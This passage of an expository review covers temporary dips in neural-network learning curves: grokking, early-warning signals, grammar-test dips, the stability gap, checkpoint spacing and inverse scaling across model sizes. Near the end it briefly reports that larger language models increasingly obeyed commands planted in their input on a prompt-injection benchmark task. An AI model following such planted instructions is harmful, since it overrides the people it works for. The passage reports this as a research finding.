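If this is right, some jumps may have no precursor, like the ecological collapses that random disturbances cause. However, Ersoy and Wiesner's networks could not memorize their examples, while Nanda and colleagues measured gradual progress directly in networks that did memorize theirs. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that several processes may be called grokking.

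### A network that overregularizes

An experiment modelled on the English past tense produced a clearer dip. In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) trained networks to reproduce a sine curve with one stretch, between x = 0.55 and x = 0.70, shifted up by 0.8. The ordinary curve corresponds to the rule "add -ed", and the shifted stretch to exceptions like "went". Sabatelli measured how far the network's output lay above the ordinary curve in the middle of the shifted stretch. The correct offset is 0.8, and an offset of 0 means the network applied the rule to the exception.

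Averaged over 20 sets of starting weights, the offset rose to about 0.65, fell to 0.43, and then recovered towards the correct value of 0.8. During the fall, its error grew from 0.15 to 0.37, which made the squared error about six times larger. Meanwhile, the network's error on the rest of the curve kept falling. The mix of training examples never changed, so this dip, unlike the one in the 1986 past-tense network, can't have come from a change in the data.

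The dip was deepest when exceptions were rare. When exceptions made up 2.5% of the 256 training examples (about six), the offset fell by around 0.5. At 40%, it hardly fell. Sabatelli also tried three other curves with the same shifted stretch. The networks dipped on two of them, in one case from 0.768 to 0.412. On the third, the network learned the exception even though the offset fell by only 0.005, so an evaluator waiting for a dip would have missed the change.

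Sabatelli concludes that the networks partly learn the exception, lose it and regain it. But the early success may be partly a coincidence. A network with small random weights tends to produce outputs near zero. The sine curve averages about −0.70 in the part of the stretch that Sabatelli measured, so an output of zero there is 0.70 above the curve, close to the correct offset of 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.89 and 0.69 for the two other curves on which performance dipped, and −0.48 for the one on which it didn't. The networks' error on the exceptions did fall by a factor of 1.5 to 2 early on, so they may also have learned something about the exceptions. Raising the whole curve by a constant would help separate the two explanations, because zero would no longer be close to the right answer.

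If the coincidence explains most of the early success, these networks resemble the child on the balance scale who considers only weight and gets some problems right for the wrong reason. The fall could then also happen when no new ability is coming. A network that learned a plain sine curve, with no shifted stretch, would fall from about 0.70 to 0 on the same measure and stay there. Its scores could look much like those of a network about to learn a rare exception, until the second network began to recover.

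### Tests that a shallow rule fails

Some experimenters design tests that a network will fail if it has learned the wrong rule. For example, a network that learns to turn "The dog can swim" into "Can the dog swim?" could be moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules work for this sentence, but they give different results for "The dog that can swim will bark". Moving the main clause's auxiliary correctly gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

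*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) trained networks on data that fit both a simple rule and a deeper one, then tested them on sentences where only the deeper rule gives the right answer. Transformers could switch to the deeper rule long after their scores on sentences like those in training had stopped improving, which the study calls structural grokking. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) points out that these networks start with a simple rule that already works on new sentences of the kind they were trained on, whereas in ordinary grokking a network starts by memorizing.

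A network that follows the shallow rule perfectly scores 0% on such a test. If the tester checks only which of the two auxiliaries comes first, guessing would score 50%, so a network could fall from 50% to 0% before it rises to 100%. The fall would happen when the network learned the shallow rule, whether or not it later learned the correct one.

A network whose score stays at the bottom for a long time may still be learning. Earlier experiments found that transformers failed to learn the deeper rule, which the 2023 study attributed to too little training. *Sometimes I am a Tree* adds that the training data influence which rule a network ends up with, whereas earlier work credited the network's design or training objective. An evaluator interpreting a score of 0% would therefore need to know whether the training data contain anything that would lead the network to drop the shallow rule.

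Networks can also get temporarily worse at combining concepts they have learned separately, such as a colour and a size. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) studied this with a network trained to reproduce its input, in which each coordinate stands for a concept. Early in training, the loss on unseen combinations can fall, rise and fall again, sometimes more than once. The paper first derived this effect for a simple two-layer network and then confirmed it in text-to-image generators.

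The case of two uncorrelated concepts gives an idea of how this can happen. Let a and b be how much of each concept the network has learned, from 0 to 1, and let m be the unwanted mixing between them, as when asking for a larger object also changes its colour. If s₁ and s₂ measure how strongly the two concepts vary in the data, the mixing changes at a rate proportional to

m × [2s₁(1 − a) + 2s₂(1 − b) − (s₁ + s₂)(a + b)].

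At the start, a and b are close to 0 and the bracket is positive, so any mixing present in the random starting weights grows. Near the end, a and b are close to 1 and the bracket is negative, so the mixing shrinks. If the network learns both concepts at the same pace, the mixing peaks exactly when a and b are halfway from 0 to 1. On this account, the mixing is a side effect of learning and is greatest midway through it rather than beforehand. The total loss rises only if the mixing adds more to it than progress on the separate concepts removes.

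### Alarms based on loss, curvature and entropy

Since accuracy barely moves during the plateau, several researchers have looked for other signs that a network is about to grok. Notsawo and colleagues used small, rapid dips in training performance as a sign. They measured how strongly the training loss oscillated over the first 400 steps, at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The combinations with strong oscillations were largely the ones in which the network had generalized by step 10,000. In one example, the network memorized its examples within 300 steps and generalized at about step 7,000, so a warning at step 400 would have come with more than 90% of the run remaining.

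The method predicts whether a network will grok, not when, because it was meant to save researchers from long runs that lead nowhere. It can be wrong when the learning rate is large, since large learning rates make the loss oscillate more without necessarily leading to grokking. The researchers also fitted a formula for how long generalization takes with a given amount of data. They labeled a run "never groks" if it hadn't generalized by 1,000 steps after the predicted time, so some of those runs might have grokked later.

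Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tested a warning sign based on how much the order of training steps matters. Xu trained the network on a small batch of examples, A, and then on another, B, restored the original weights, and trained on B and then A. The *commutator defect* is the distance between the two resulting sets of weights, divided by the product of the sizes of the two steps. If the slope of the loss is the same everywhere, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero. A large defect means the loss surface is strongly curved. Xu's method gives a warning when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early level.

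Xu applied the alarm to two tasks, translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Of the 12 networks that grokked the command task, 11 set off the alarm beforehand and one never did. All 15 that grokked the bracket task set it off beforehand. The median notice was several thousand steps on both tasks. The alarm was much worse at indicating when the jump would come, as runs that differed only in their random seed make clear:

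| Task | Learning rate | Alarm at step | Grokking at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| Brackets | 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| Brackets | 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |
| Commands | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Commands | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Commands | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |

On the bracket task, networks with earlier alarms grokked later. On the command task, two networks set off the alarm at the same step but grokked 12,000 steps apart. Xu reports that lead time follows a power law in the grokking step, with a close fit (R² = 0.99 for commands). But lead time is the grokking step minus the alarm step, and most alarms come so early that lead time nearly equals the grokking step. The formula also takes the grokking step as an input, which is the number an evaluator wants to find.

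There is better evidence that the curvature plays some part in grokking. Suppressing the associated weight changes delayed or prevented grokking on both tasks, and mild disturbances that increased the defect sped it up. An earlier study by Xu of modular arithmetic found no such speed-up. In that study, curvature also grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked, so a rise in curvature could be a false alarm.

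Some of Xu's networks also had dips in accuracy. On the bracket task at the highest learning rate, accuracy crossed the 98% criterion 80 to 87 times per run. One network first reached 98% at step 900 but didn't hold it for three tests in a row until step 11,900. Its alarm went off at step 900 too. Xu counts this as 11,000 steps of warning, but the alarm gave no warning before the network first reached 98%. Like the infants who stood on some days and not on others, this network could already do the task while its score was still dipping.

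Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over the available directions. If pₖ is the share of the variation along direction k, and there are d directions, the entropy is

H = −(Σ pₖ ln pₖ) / ln d.

H is 1 when the activity spreads evenly across all directions and 0 when it all lies along one. With 128 directions, an H of 0.78 corresponds to an even spread over about 44 of them, and 0.61 to about 19. In ten networks learning addition modulo 97, H fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at the moment of grokking. H then kept falling slowly and never recovered, so this was not a dip.

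Truong and colleagues describe 0.609 as a critical threshold that every network crossed before it generalized. That can't be right for all ten networks, because 0.609 is the average value of H at grokking, and the individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. A network that grokked at 0.654 had not yet fallen to the threshold. The lead time they report, an average of 1,020 steps in runs that averaged 14,360, comes from a different alarm, triggered when H drops by more than 0.05 within a short window. That alarm preceded grokking in all ten runs. In a second task, which used rearrangements of five objects, it preceded grokking in only five of ten runs, which the researchers attribute to how quickly those networks grokked.

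They also used the distance between H and 0.609 to forecast how many steps remained before grokking. The forecast explained about 54% of the variation, and individual predictions had a margin of error of roughly 6,000 steps. Their quoted average error of 4.1% applies to forecasts made just before grokking, when a forecast is least useful. Interfering with the fall in H delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, which suggests that the two are linked. But in a simpler type of network trained on a similar task, H fell to 0.15 and the network didn't generalize in 80,000 steps.

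### Representations that collapse and recover

In *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, Billa (2026) calculates the effective number of dimensions in a network's internal activity on the examples of one task. Activity spread evenly over ten directions gives 10. Of the internal measures, this one most resembles a dip, because it drops sharply when training starts and then partly recovers. For modular arithmetic, its lowest value is about 2 in networks of every size, perhaps because the circle that Nanda and colleagues found needs only two dimensions.

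Billa trained transformers on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting, addition and multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. The first version of the study, from February 2026, covered five network sizes and counted a task as learned once accuracy stayed above 10%. For hard tasks, the collapse came before learning in 75 to 100% of cases, depending on network size. The current version adds a sixth size, raises the accuracy threshold to 50%, and drops sorting from the hard tasks, leaving three. Its main result is that the collapse came first in all 54 combinations of hard task, size and random seed, although a separate count in the same version gives 89% for two of the sizes.

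This hit rate is less impressive than it looks, because the first version defined hard tasks as those that take more than 1,000 steps to learn. The collapse reaches its lowest point within the first 200 to 1,000 steps on every task, but almost anything that happens at the start of training would come before a hard task is learned. Issuing a warning at step 1,000 of every run, without looking at performance, would have done about as well.

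For the same reason, the collapse gives no useful date. These are the steps at which networks of four sizes reached 50% accuracy in the current version:

| Task | 405,000 parameters | 7.4 million | 85 million | 151 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying one digit by two | 6,900 | 4,700 | 3,500 | 3,400 |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 7,500 | 6,900 | 7,900 | 13,000 |
| Modular arithmetic (13 to 23) | 16,000 | 8,100 | 6,000 | 5,800 |
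| Multiplying two digits by two | never | 56,000 | 43,000 | never |

The wait after the collapse ranged from a few thousand steps to more than 50,000. Two networks never reached 50% on the hardest multiplication during training, so for them the collapse was a false alarm. Every network met the first version's 10% criterion on every task, so these failures would not have shown up under it.

Billa also checked whether the depth of the collapse predicts which task a network will learn first. Depth separates easy tasks from hard ones, but the task descriptions are enough to do that. In the first version of the paper, depth gave the right order for only 27% of pairs of easy tasks, which is worse than chance. It gave the right order for 78% of pairs of hard tasks, mostly because sorting was clearly the easiest of them and multiplication the hardest. The current version no longer counts sorting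 as hard, and it reports near-chance accuracy within each group. The order in which networks learn some tasks also changes with network size. In the table, the smallest network learned three-digit addition long before modular arithmetic, and the two largest did the reverse. In the first version, the collapse predicted such swaps correctly 26% of the time.

A simpler measure gave earlier warning of the same abilities. Billa tracked the average log-probability that the network gave to the right answer, and noted when it was halfway between its first and last values. The network always reached this halfway point before 50% accuracy, in 3 to 15 times fewer steps. For a task learned at step 15,000, the halfway point would fall between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Accuracy at that point was typically still between 0% and 15%. An evaluator can't use this exact measure during training, because the final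 value isn't known yet, but a steady rise in the probability of right answers would be visible long before the network got many right.

Billa then found the collapse very early in the training of the Pythia language models. On seven kinds of test, including grammar, arithmetic and factual recall, the effective number of dimensions reached its lowest point between about steps 32 and 256 of 143,000. In the first version, the task-by-task changes that followed were not useful as warnings either. They lagged behind the model's behaviour at 160 million parameters and gave mixed results at 410 million. A model with 2.8 billion parameters showed nothing distinctive around step 65,000, when its arithmetic changed abruptly.

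Billa attributes this to the training data, since ordinary text mixes many skills together and the test questions were not drawn from it. The test sets were also small, with 16 to 200 questions each. The current version adds a successful case, a hard task that the 2.8-billion-parameter model learned about 49,000 steps after the collapse. But performance on all seven tests collapsed at nearly the same time, at the very start of training, so no one could have used the collapse to predict which ability was coming or when.

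## Dips in the training records of language models

The best records of dips in language models come from grammar tests, because researchers can generate thousands of sentence pairs from templates and score every checkpoint on them. In *ZhoBLiMP*, for example, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 3 billion tokens of Chinese books. They trained each size three times with different random seeds and tested 47 checkpoints per model, or 705 in total. The test covers 118 sentence patterns in 15 areas of Chinese grammar, with 300 pairs per pattern.

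### Small dips in Chinese and English

Averaged over the 15 models, accuracy in most areas hardly changed during the first 100 million tokens, then rose steeply and levelled off at about 1 billion. In at least four areas it fell a little, at around 100 million tokens, before it rose. One of these is the *ba* construction, which puts the object before the verb. Liu and colleagues fitted the curves with the formula

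F(n) = P∞ − (P∞ − P₀) × exp(−αn^β) + k × U((n − n₀)/s), where U(x) = −x/(1 + x²).

Here n is the number of tokens the model has been trained on. The first part describes steady improvement from an accuracy of P₀ to a final P∞, at a pace set by α and β. The last term adds the dip. U is 0.5 at x = −1 and −0.5 at x = 1, and approaches zero further out in both directions, so the term raises the curve just before n₀ and lowers it just after, by up to k/2 each time. With k = 10 percentage points, the term alone would lower accuracy by 10 points. If steady improvement adds 6 points over the same stretch, accuracy falls by only 4. If it adds 12, accuracy ends 2 points higher than it began, and the dip may go unnoticed.

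The formula helps little in forecasting a recovery, because at the lowest point a permanent decline (P∞ below P₀ and no dip term) would fit the scores so far about as well as a temporary dip.

To find out why accuracy falls, Liu and colleagues examined one sentence pattern in the 410-million-parameter model. Word for word, the correct sentence is "That man will do what?" and the incorrect one is "Any man will do what?" They measured the model's preference separately for the subject and for the rest of the sentence. During the first million tokens, the model began to prefer "any man" but had no preference for the rest, so its accuracy fell. Between 10 and 100 million tokens, it switched to "that man". At around 100 million, it also began to give the rest of the sentence a higher probability when the subject was correct, and accuracy improved. Liu and colleagues suspect that models learn what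 is common within a phrase before they learn how distant parts of a sentence fit together.

The switch to "that man" is weak evidence that the model has learned the grammatical rule. The model processes text from left to right, so it assigns a probability to the subject before it processes the question that makes "any" wrong. It may have learned only that more sentences start with "that man". Only its preference about the rest of the sentence can reflect the rule, so some of the recovery in accuracy may be unrelated to the rule. This model's accuracy also began to fall within the first million tokens, much earlier than the small drop in the averaged curves, so the same explanation may not apply to both.

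Scores on English grammar tests can follow similar curves. In *Fifty Shapes of BLiMP*, Bastian Bunzeck and Sina Zarrieß (2024) tracked language models' scores during training on BLiMP, a test that covers 67 sentence patterns. Many curves rose and levelled off, but others were S-shaped, U-shaped or erratic. On some patterns, the models kept preferring ungrammatical sentences to grammatical ones.

### A dip caused by one wrong rule

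The best-explained dip comes from a study of subject-verb agreement. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The athlete near the bikes", where the noun just before the verb differs in number from the subject.

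At first, nearly every model gave "is" the higher probability whatever the subject, because "is" is the more common word. Between about steps 128 and 512, the models began to match the verb to the noun just before it. Accuracy rose sharply on "The athletes are" and fell sharply on "The athlete near the bikes is". After that, it improved on every type of sentence. A model that followed each rule perfectly would score as follows:

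| Sentence | Always choose "is" | Match the nearest noun | Match the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete is | right | right | right |
| The athletes are | wrong | right | right |
| The athlete near the bike is | right | right | right |
| The athlete near the bikes is | right | wrong | right |
| The athletes near the bike are | wrong | wrong | right |
| The athletes near the bikes are | wrong | right | right |
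| Share of sentences right | 50% | 67% | 100% |

The average score rises with each change of rule, so the dip appears only when the tester sorts the questions by type, as on the balance scale.

The table also suggests how to recognise a dip caused by a change of rule. Accuracy on some types of sentence rose sharply at the same steps at which it fell on another, and the new errors were the ones that matching the verb to the nearest noun would cause. Random damage to the model would have moved accuracy on all six types towards 50%. For most other verbs, the plural form is the more common one ("admire" rather than "admires"). With these verbs, Michaelov and Arnett found the opposite pattern, in which accuracy fell on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun in between.

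Results for singular verbs that consist of two tokens also support this explanation. To predict the second token from the noun, the model has to look back two tokens instead of one, and for these verbs the fall came later and was smaller. This fits a more general pattern in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), which followed five training runs. According to Trott's *How a model got its weights*, those models' predictions were most similar to plain word frequencies at about step 1,000, then to the frequencies of word pairs, and then to those of longer and longer sequences.

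How much warning this dip gives depends on the ability being predicted. Models can handle simple sentences like "The athletes are" by matching the verb to the nearest noun, so that ability appeared at the same time as the dip, much as "goed" appears along with the past-tense rule. The dip came before the models could handle sentences with a second noun, but it would be a useful warning only if models usually give up rules like matching the nearest noun.

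### Wrong rules that models keep

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* tracked how a model of Meta's OPT design, trained on 100 million words, performed during training on the 67 grammatical patterns in the BLiMP benchmark. For each pattern, it compared how well the model predicted the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, averaging the results over the first 30% of checkpoints and then over the last 30%.

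| Preference early in training | Preference late in training | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | Grammatical | 34 |
| Ungrammatical | Grammatical | 9 |
| Ungrammatical | Ungrammatical | 24 |
| Grammatical | Ungrammatical | 0 |

The model started with the wrong preference on 33 patterns and recovered on nine of them, or 27%. It kept the right preference on the other 34. In this run, an early wrong preference usually lasted to the end.

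Some of the 24 might have recovered with more than 30,800 steps of training. Others may have little to do with grammar. In several patterns, the paired sentences use different verbs, so the model may have scored the ungrammatical sentence higher because its verb is more common.

One of the 24 patterns is agreement across a relative clause, where the model preferred the verb that fits the words just before it. The Pythia models made the same kind of error with "near the bikes" and later stopped making it, but they trained on far more text and had easier sentences. An evaluator who finds that errors follow one wrong rule can therefore rule out noise as the reason for the low score, but can't tell from the errors whether the model will stop following the rule.

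A recovery can also be hard to date, even afterwards. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* used two statistical methods to estimate when the model's preference changed. For the nine patterns that recovered, the average was step 20,367 by one method and step 6,994 by the other.

The smaller Chinese models also ended their training choosing the wrong sentence more often than the right one on some tests. The 14-million-parameter model scored 34.9% on 900 pairs testing omitted words, and the 160-million-parameter model scored 39.9% on 1,800 pairs testing words like "himself" and "herself". Both scores are more than eight standard errors below the 50% expected from guessing.

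Scores on tasks other than grammar also sometimes fall without recovering. In 2023 James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen found eight tasks on which the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, got worse as training went on. They included TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The scores had not recovered by the end of training, so none of these falls was a dip.

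*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a much smaller model trained on dialogue, which passed 60% on one grammar test after about 7 million tokens and then got worse. Its score on a test of keeping track of objects moved up and down between 20% and 40% throughout the 19 checkpoints, so any of the small rises could have looked like the start of a recovery.

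### New training data

Developers often continue to train a finished model on new text, for instance to improve its medical knowledge. Its scores on tasks it could already do tend to drop and then recover, which researchers call the *stability gap*. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024), Guo, Fu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model on 50 billion more tokens of medical text. Its average score on four sets of medical questions fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and rose above the original level. TinyLlama, a smaller model that had already been trained on 3 trillion tokens, showed the same pattern. Both models steadily got better at predicting medical text throughout. A Pythia model trained further on general web text had a similar dip on ten common-sense tasks.

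A toy model with two adjustable weights, x and y, shows how this can happen. Suppose that the old task requires x = 0 and the new one requires x + y = 1. Setting x = 0 and y = 1 solves both, so the model never has to give up the old task. Training starts at x = y = 0. The old task is already solved there, so it exerts no pull on the weights, and the new task pushes both of them up equally. Only when x has moved away from zero does the old task begin to pull it back, while y continues to rise. If training gives both tasks equal importance, the weights change as

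dx/dt = (1 − x − y) − x and dy/dt = 1 − x − y.

| Time | Error on the old task (x) | Error on the new task (1 − x − y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Performance on the old task drops and then recovers, even though its examples stay in the training data. This pattern, called the stability gap, also appears in experiments on real networks. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites studies that found it even when training included all the old data, and even when the old and new tasks came from the same distribution. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) notes that some models never regain what they lost, and describes an extreme version of the gap in models learning a new language.

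Guo and colleagues think that medical scores fell because answering the questions takes both medical knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, and the new text temporarily damaged the second. As evidence, they show that common-sense scores also fell and recovered. They also show that early in training, the network's lower layers changed over 1.35 times as much as its upper layers, which they associate with knowledge of specific tasks. Both findings fit the explanation, but neither is a direct measure of the ability to follow instructions.

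An evaluator can recognise a stability gap by its timing and breadth. It begins when the data change, and it can affect unrelated skills together, whereas the switch to the nearest noun made some sentences harder and others easier. Mixing in old data is a more direct test, because if the dip shrinks, the change of data probably caused it. When Guo and colleagues mixed the medical text with other text in proportions close to those of the original training, scores after the first pass were higher.

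OpenLLaMA ended up better at medical questions than before, so this dip came before an improvement. But the developers had chosen medical text for that purpose, so they had reason to expect the improvement without seeing a dip.

### Loss spikes, restarts and noise

Sometimes the loss jumps suddenly during training and then comes back down. In such a *loss spike*, one or more oversized adjustments push the weights to worse values, and the model predicts all kinds of text less accurately until further training corrects them. In 2022, the Google team that trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, reported about 20 spikes. Each time, the team returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text. When the team trained on the same batches starting from a different checkpoint, no spike occurred, so the text alone did not cause the spikes.

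Spikes are easy to identify because developers record the loss at every step. If a test score and the general loss get worse and recover together, a spike is the likely cause. A spike can't explain the dip in the Pythia model that confused the two names, because its loss kept falling.

Raising the learning rate again can have a similar effect. This rate controls the size of each adjustment to the model, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run so that the model settles. They often raise it again when they continue training. Kshitij Gupta and colleagues found in 2023 that this first increases the loss on both old and new text but leads to better performance later. Because developers tend to introduce new data at the same time, the two causes are easy to confuse. Researchers can separate them by raising the rate on the old data, or by introducing the new data at a low rate.

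Scores also vary between neighbouring checkpoints for no lasting reason. Every batch shifts the weights slightly, which can reverse the order of two answers that have almost the same probability. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are this close. If each of them flips independently, the score varies with a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points. But if they all depend on the same thing, such as the balance between "is" and "are", they can flip together and move the score by 10 points. The usual formula for the standard error does not cover this variation, so researchers have to measure it.

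In *Signal and Noise*, David Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimate the noise in a score from how much it varies over the last few checkpoints of a run. They also recommend averaging the scores of several checkpoints, which makes finished models easier to compare but would flatten a short dip. Because the noise estimate uses only the last checkpoints, it may be too low for early training, when the learning rate is higher and the adjustments to the model are larger.

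Repeated runs are a better check for early dips. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten at each of five sizes, and found training largely stable. If noise makes a score equally likely to rise or fall between two checkpoints, all ten runs will fall together about once in 1,000 comparisons. The chance of this happening at least once across the 153 gaps between a Pythia model's checkpoints is about 14%, so a shared fall is convincing only if it is large, lasts for several checkpoints or occurs where someone predicted it. The agreement dip is fairly convincing by this standard because it appeared across model sizes and in mirror image for other verbs, though Michaelov and Arnett found some variation between runs and less stable patterns in the smaller models.

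A temporary drop in agreement between repeated training runs can also look like a drop in performance, but it can happen without any run getting worse at the task. Trott compared how strongly different runs of the same Pythia model preferred "I gave him the ball" to "I gave the ball to him". The runs became more alike after about 0.5 to 1 billion tokens, then less alike for a time. In larger models, they then became more alike again.

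### How close together checkpoints need to be

Checkpoints saved every d steps are certain to catch a dip that lasts L steps only if d is no larger than L. With wider gaps, the chance of catching it is L/d. One low score could be noise, so it is safer to have three checkpoints within the dip, which requires a spacing of L/3 or less. That spacing also captures at least two-thirds of the dip's depth if the score falls and recovers in straight lines, because the lowest checkpoint score then reflects at least 1 − d/L of the full depth.

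For most of a Pythia training run, a dip must last at least 3,000 steps to guarantee that three checkpoints fall within it. Guo and colleagues tested OpenLLaMA every 5 billion tokens and found the lowest score at the first test, so the actual low may have come earlier and been lower.

Training steps differ in size between models, so tokens are a better unit for comparison. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained small models with about 100,000 tokens per step and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The models first reached 80% accuracy on grammar questions whose key phrase had occurred in the training text, and did so 100 to 900 steps (10 to 90 million tokens) later on questions whose phrase had not. This delay gives an idea of how quickly grammar can develop, although it isn't a dip.

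Newer and larger models have wider gaps at this stage. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, compared Pythia with OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters that trained on 5.9 trillion tokens. In the Pythia models, the probability of correct word forms began to rise at or before about 100 million tokens. The developers of OLMo 3 have not released checkpoints from that early phase. The three records differ greatly in what they could reveal about a dip at 100 million tokens, where Liu and colleagues saw theirs:

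| Training record | Tokens per step | Nearest checkpoints to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Muckatira and colleagues | 0.1 million | one every 10 million tokens |
| Pythia | 2.1 million | 67 million and 134 million |
| OLMo 3 | 4.2 million | 0 and 4.2 billion |

Larger models may have dips at different token counts. But if OLMo 3 went through the agreement dip when the Pythia models did, between about 270 million and 1.1 billion tokens, its public checkpoints do not show it.

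Researchers can widen the gaps further by testing only some checkpoints. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. These included steps 1,000 and 3,000 but not step 2,000, where the 160-million-parameter model did worst on the names.

A better schedule would save three checkpoints for every doubling of the step count, each about 26% later than the last. This would guarantee three readings in any dip that lasts until at least twice the step at which it began. A run of 143,000 steps contains about 17 doublings, so the schedule needs roughly 52 checkpoints, a third as many as Pythia has. But the gaps between checkpoints become very wide late in training. After step 100,000, the next checkpoint would come at about step 126,000, so a developer who also wants to catch short dips late in training would have to add evenly spaced checkpoints.

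Researchers who know when a change is coming can save more checkpoints around that point. In *Cross-Linguistic Effects in Bilingual Phoneme BabyLMs* (2026), small models started training on one language and switched to English partway through. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and added extra ones right after the switch, close together at first and then further apart. The records contain a temporary pattern in word learning that is absent from the final scores.

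Developers can't schedule checkpoints this way for a change of rule, because they don't know when it will happen. They can instead run a short test every few steps and save only the score for each type of question, which takes almost no storage. They would still have to choose the questions in advance.

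## Comparisons across model sizes

In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions, which the organisers tested on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The largest of these models used more than 100,000 times as much training computation as the smallest. Eleven tasks won prizes, and on most of them, larger models scored lower in most model families.

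### Declines that reversed

Google had a larger model than any in the contest. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tried the eleven tasks on four sizes of PaLM, the largest of which used about five times as much training computation as any contest model. They classed six tasks as U-shaped, four as still declining and one as improving throughout. Ten of the tasks have two options each, so guessing scores 50%. PaLM's percentages on them were:

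| Task | What the model has to do | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Classed as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its result | 47 | 20 | 45 | 88 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | 41 | 38 | 27 | 60 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid deduction | 100 | 0 | 58 | 76 | U-shaped |
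| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes | 93 | 73 | 77 | 83 | U-shaped |
| Negation QA | Answer a question that contains "not" | 44 | 46 | 29 | 40 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous saying a new ending | 55 | 34 | 31 | 40 | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | Choose new information over repeated information | 50 | 50 | 36 | 37 | Declining |
| Redefine | Use a symbol's new meaning | 72 | 65 | 57 | 44 | Declining |
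| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Declining |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation instead of copying the last answer | 22 | 40 | 45 | 91 | Improving |

Only Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs show a full recovery, with the largest model scoring above the smallest. On the other four U-shaped tasks the recovery is partial, and on two of those the largest model still scores below chance. Modus Tollens is a special case because the correct answer to every question is "Yes". A small model that always answers "Yes" scores 100% without any logical reasoning, and a slight change in its bias toward that answer can lower its score to zero.

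The curves are also weaker evidence than they appear. The smallest PaLM model trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion, so the first change in each row could reflect more training as well as greater size. For Sig Figs, Negation QA and Memo Trap, the evidence of a recovery comes from a single model. The eleventh task, Prompt Injection, tests whether a model ignores a command planted in its input. Its loss rose from 0.3 to 2.2, then fell to 1.7, reversing about a quarter of the rise. Wei and colleagues classed this task as declining but classed Memo Trap, which recovered about two-fifths of its drop, as U-shaped.

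Later models did better on some of the tasks that had not reversed. McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 performed well on Into the Unknown and had mixed results on Pattern Match Suppression, but scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested nine of the tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, which all reason before they answer. All three stayed above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. More reasoning mostly helped or made no difference, though it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score on Memo Trap. The tasks became easier for newer models, but these models differ from PaLM in training as well as size, so their scores don't show that size alone would have been enough.

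On the Hindsight Neglect task, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. A forecaster following the series would have seen only decline until GPT-4 solved the task. McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody knows how to predict the scale at which such a reversal will happen. Trends can also reverse in the other direction. On the Prompt Injection task, loss in several model families fell at first, then rose in larger models, which had become better at following instructions, including those planted in the input.

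### Reading the question but not the "not"

The usual explanation for these curves is a *distractor task*, an easier task that resembles the real one but leads to wrong answers. In one Negation QA question, the model must choose whether a beagle is not a type of "dog" or not a type of "pigeon". A small model can't handle the format and scores near chance. A medium-sized model can link beagles to dogs but doesn't account for the "not", so it picks "dog", and its score on such questions falls below chance. If a still larger model takes the "not" into account, its score rises again.

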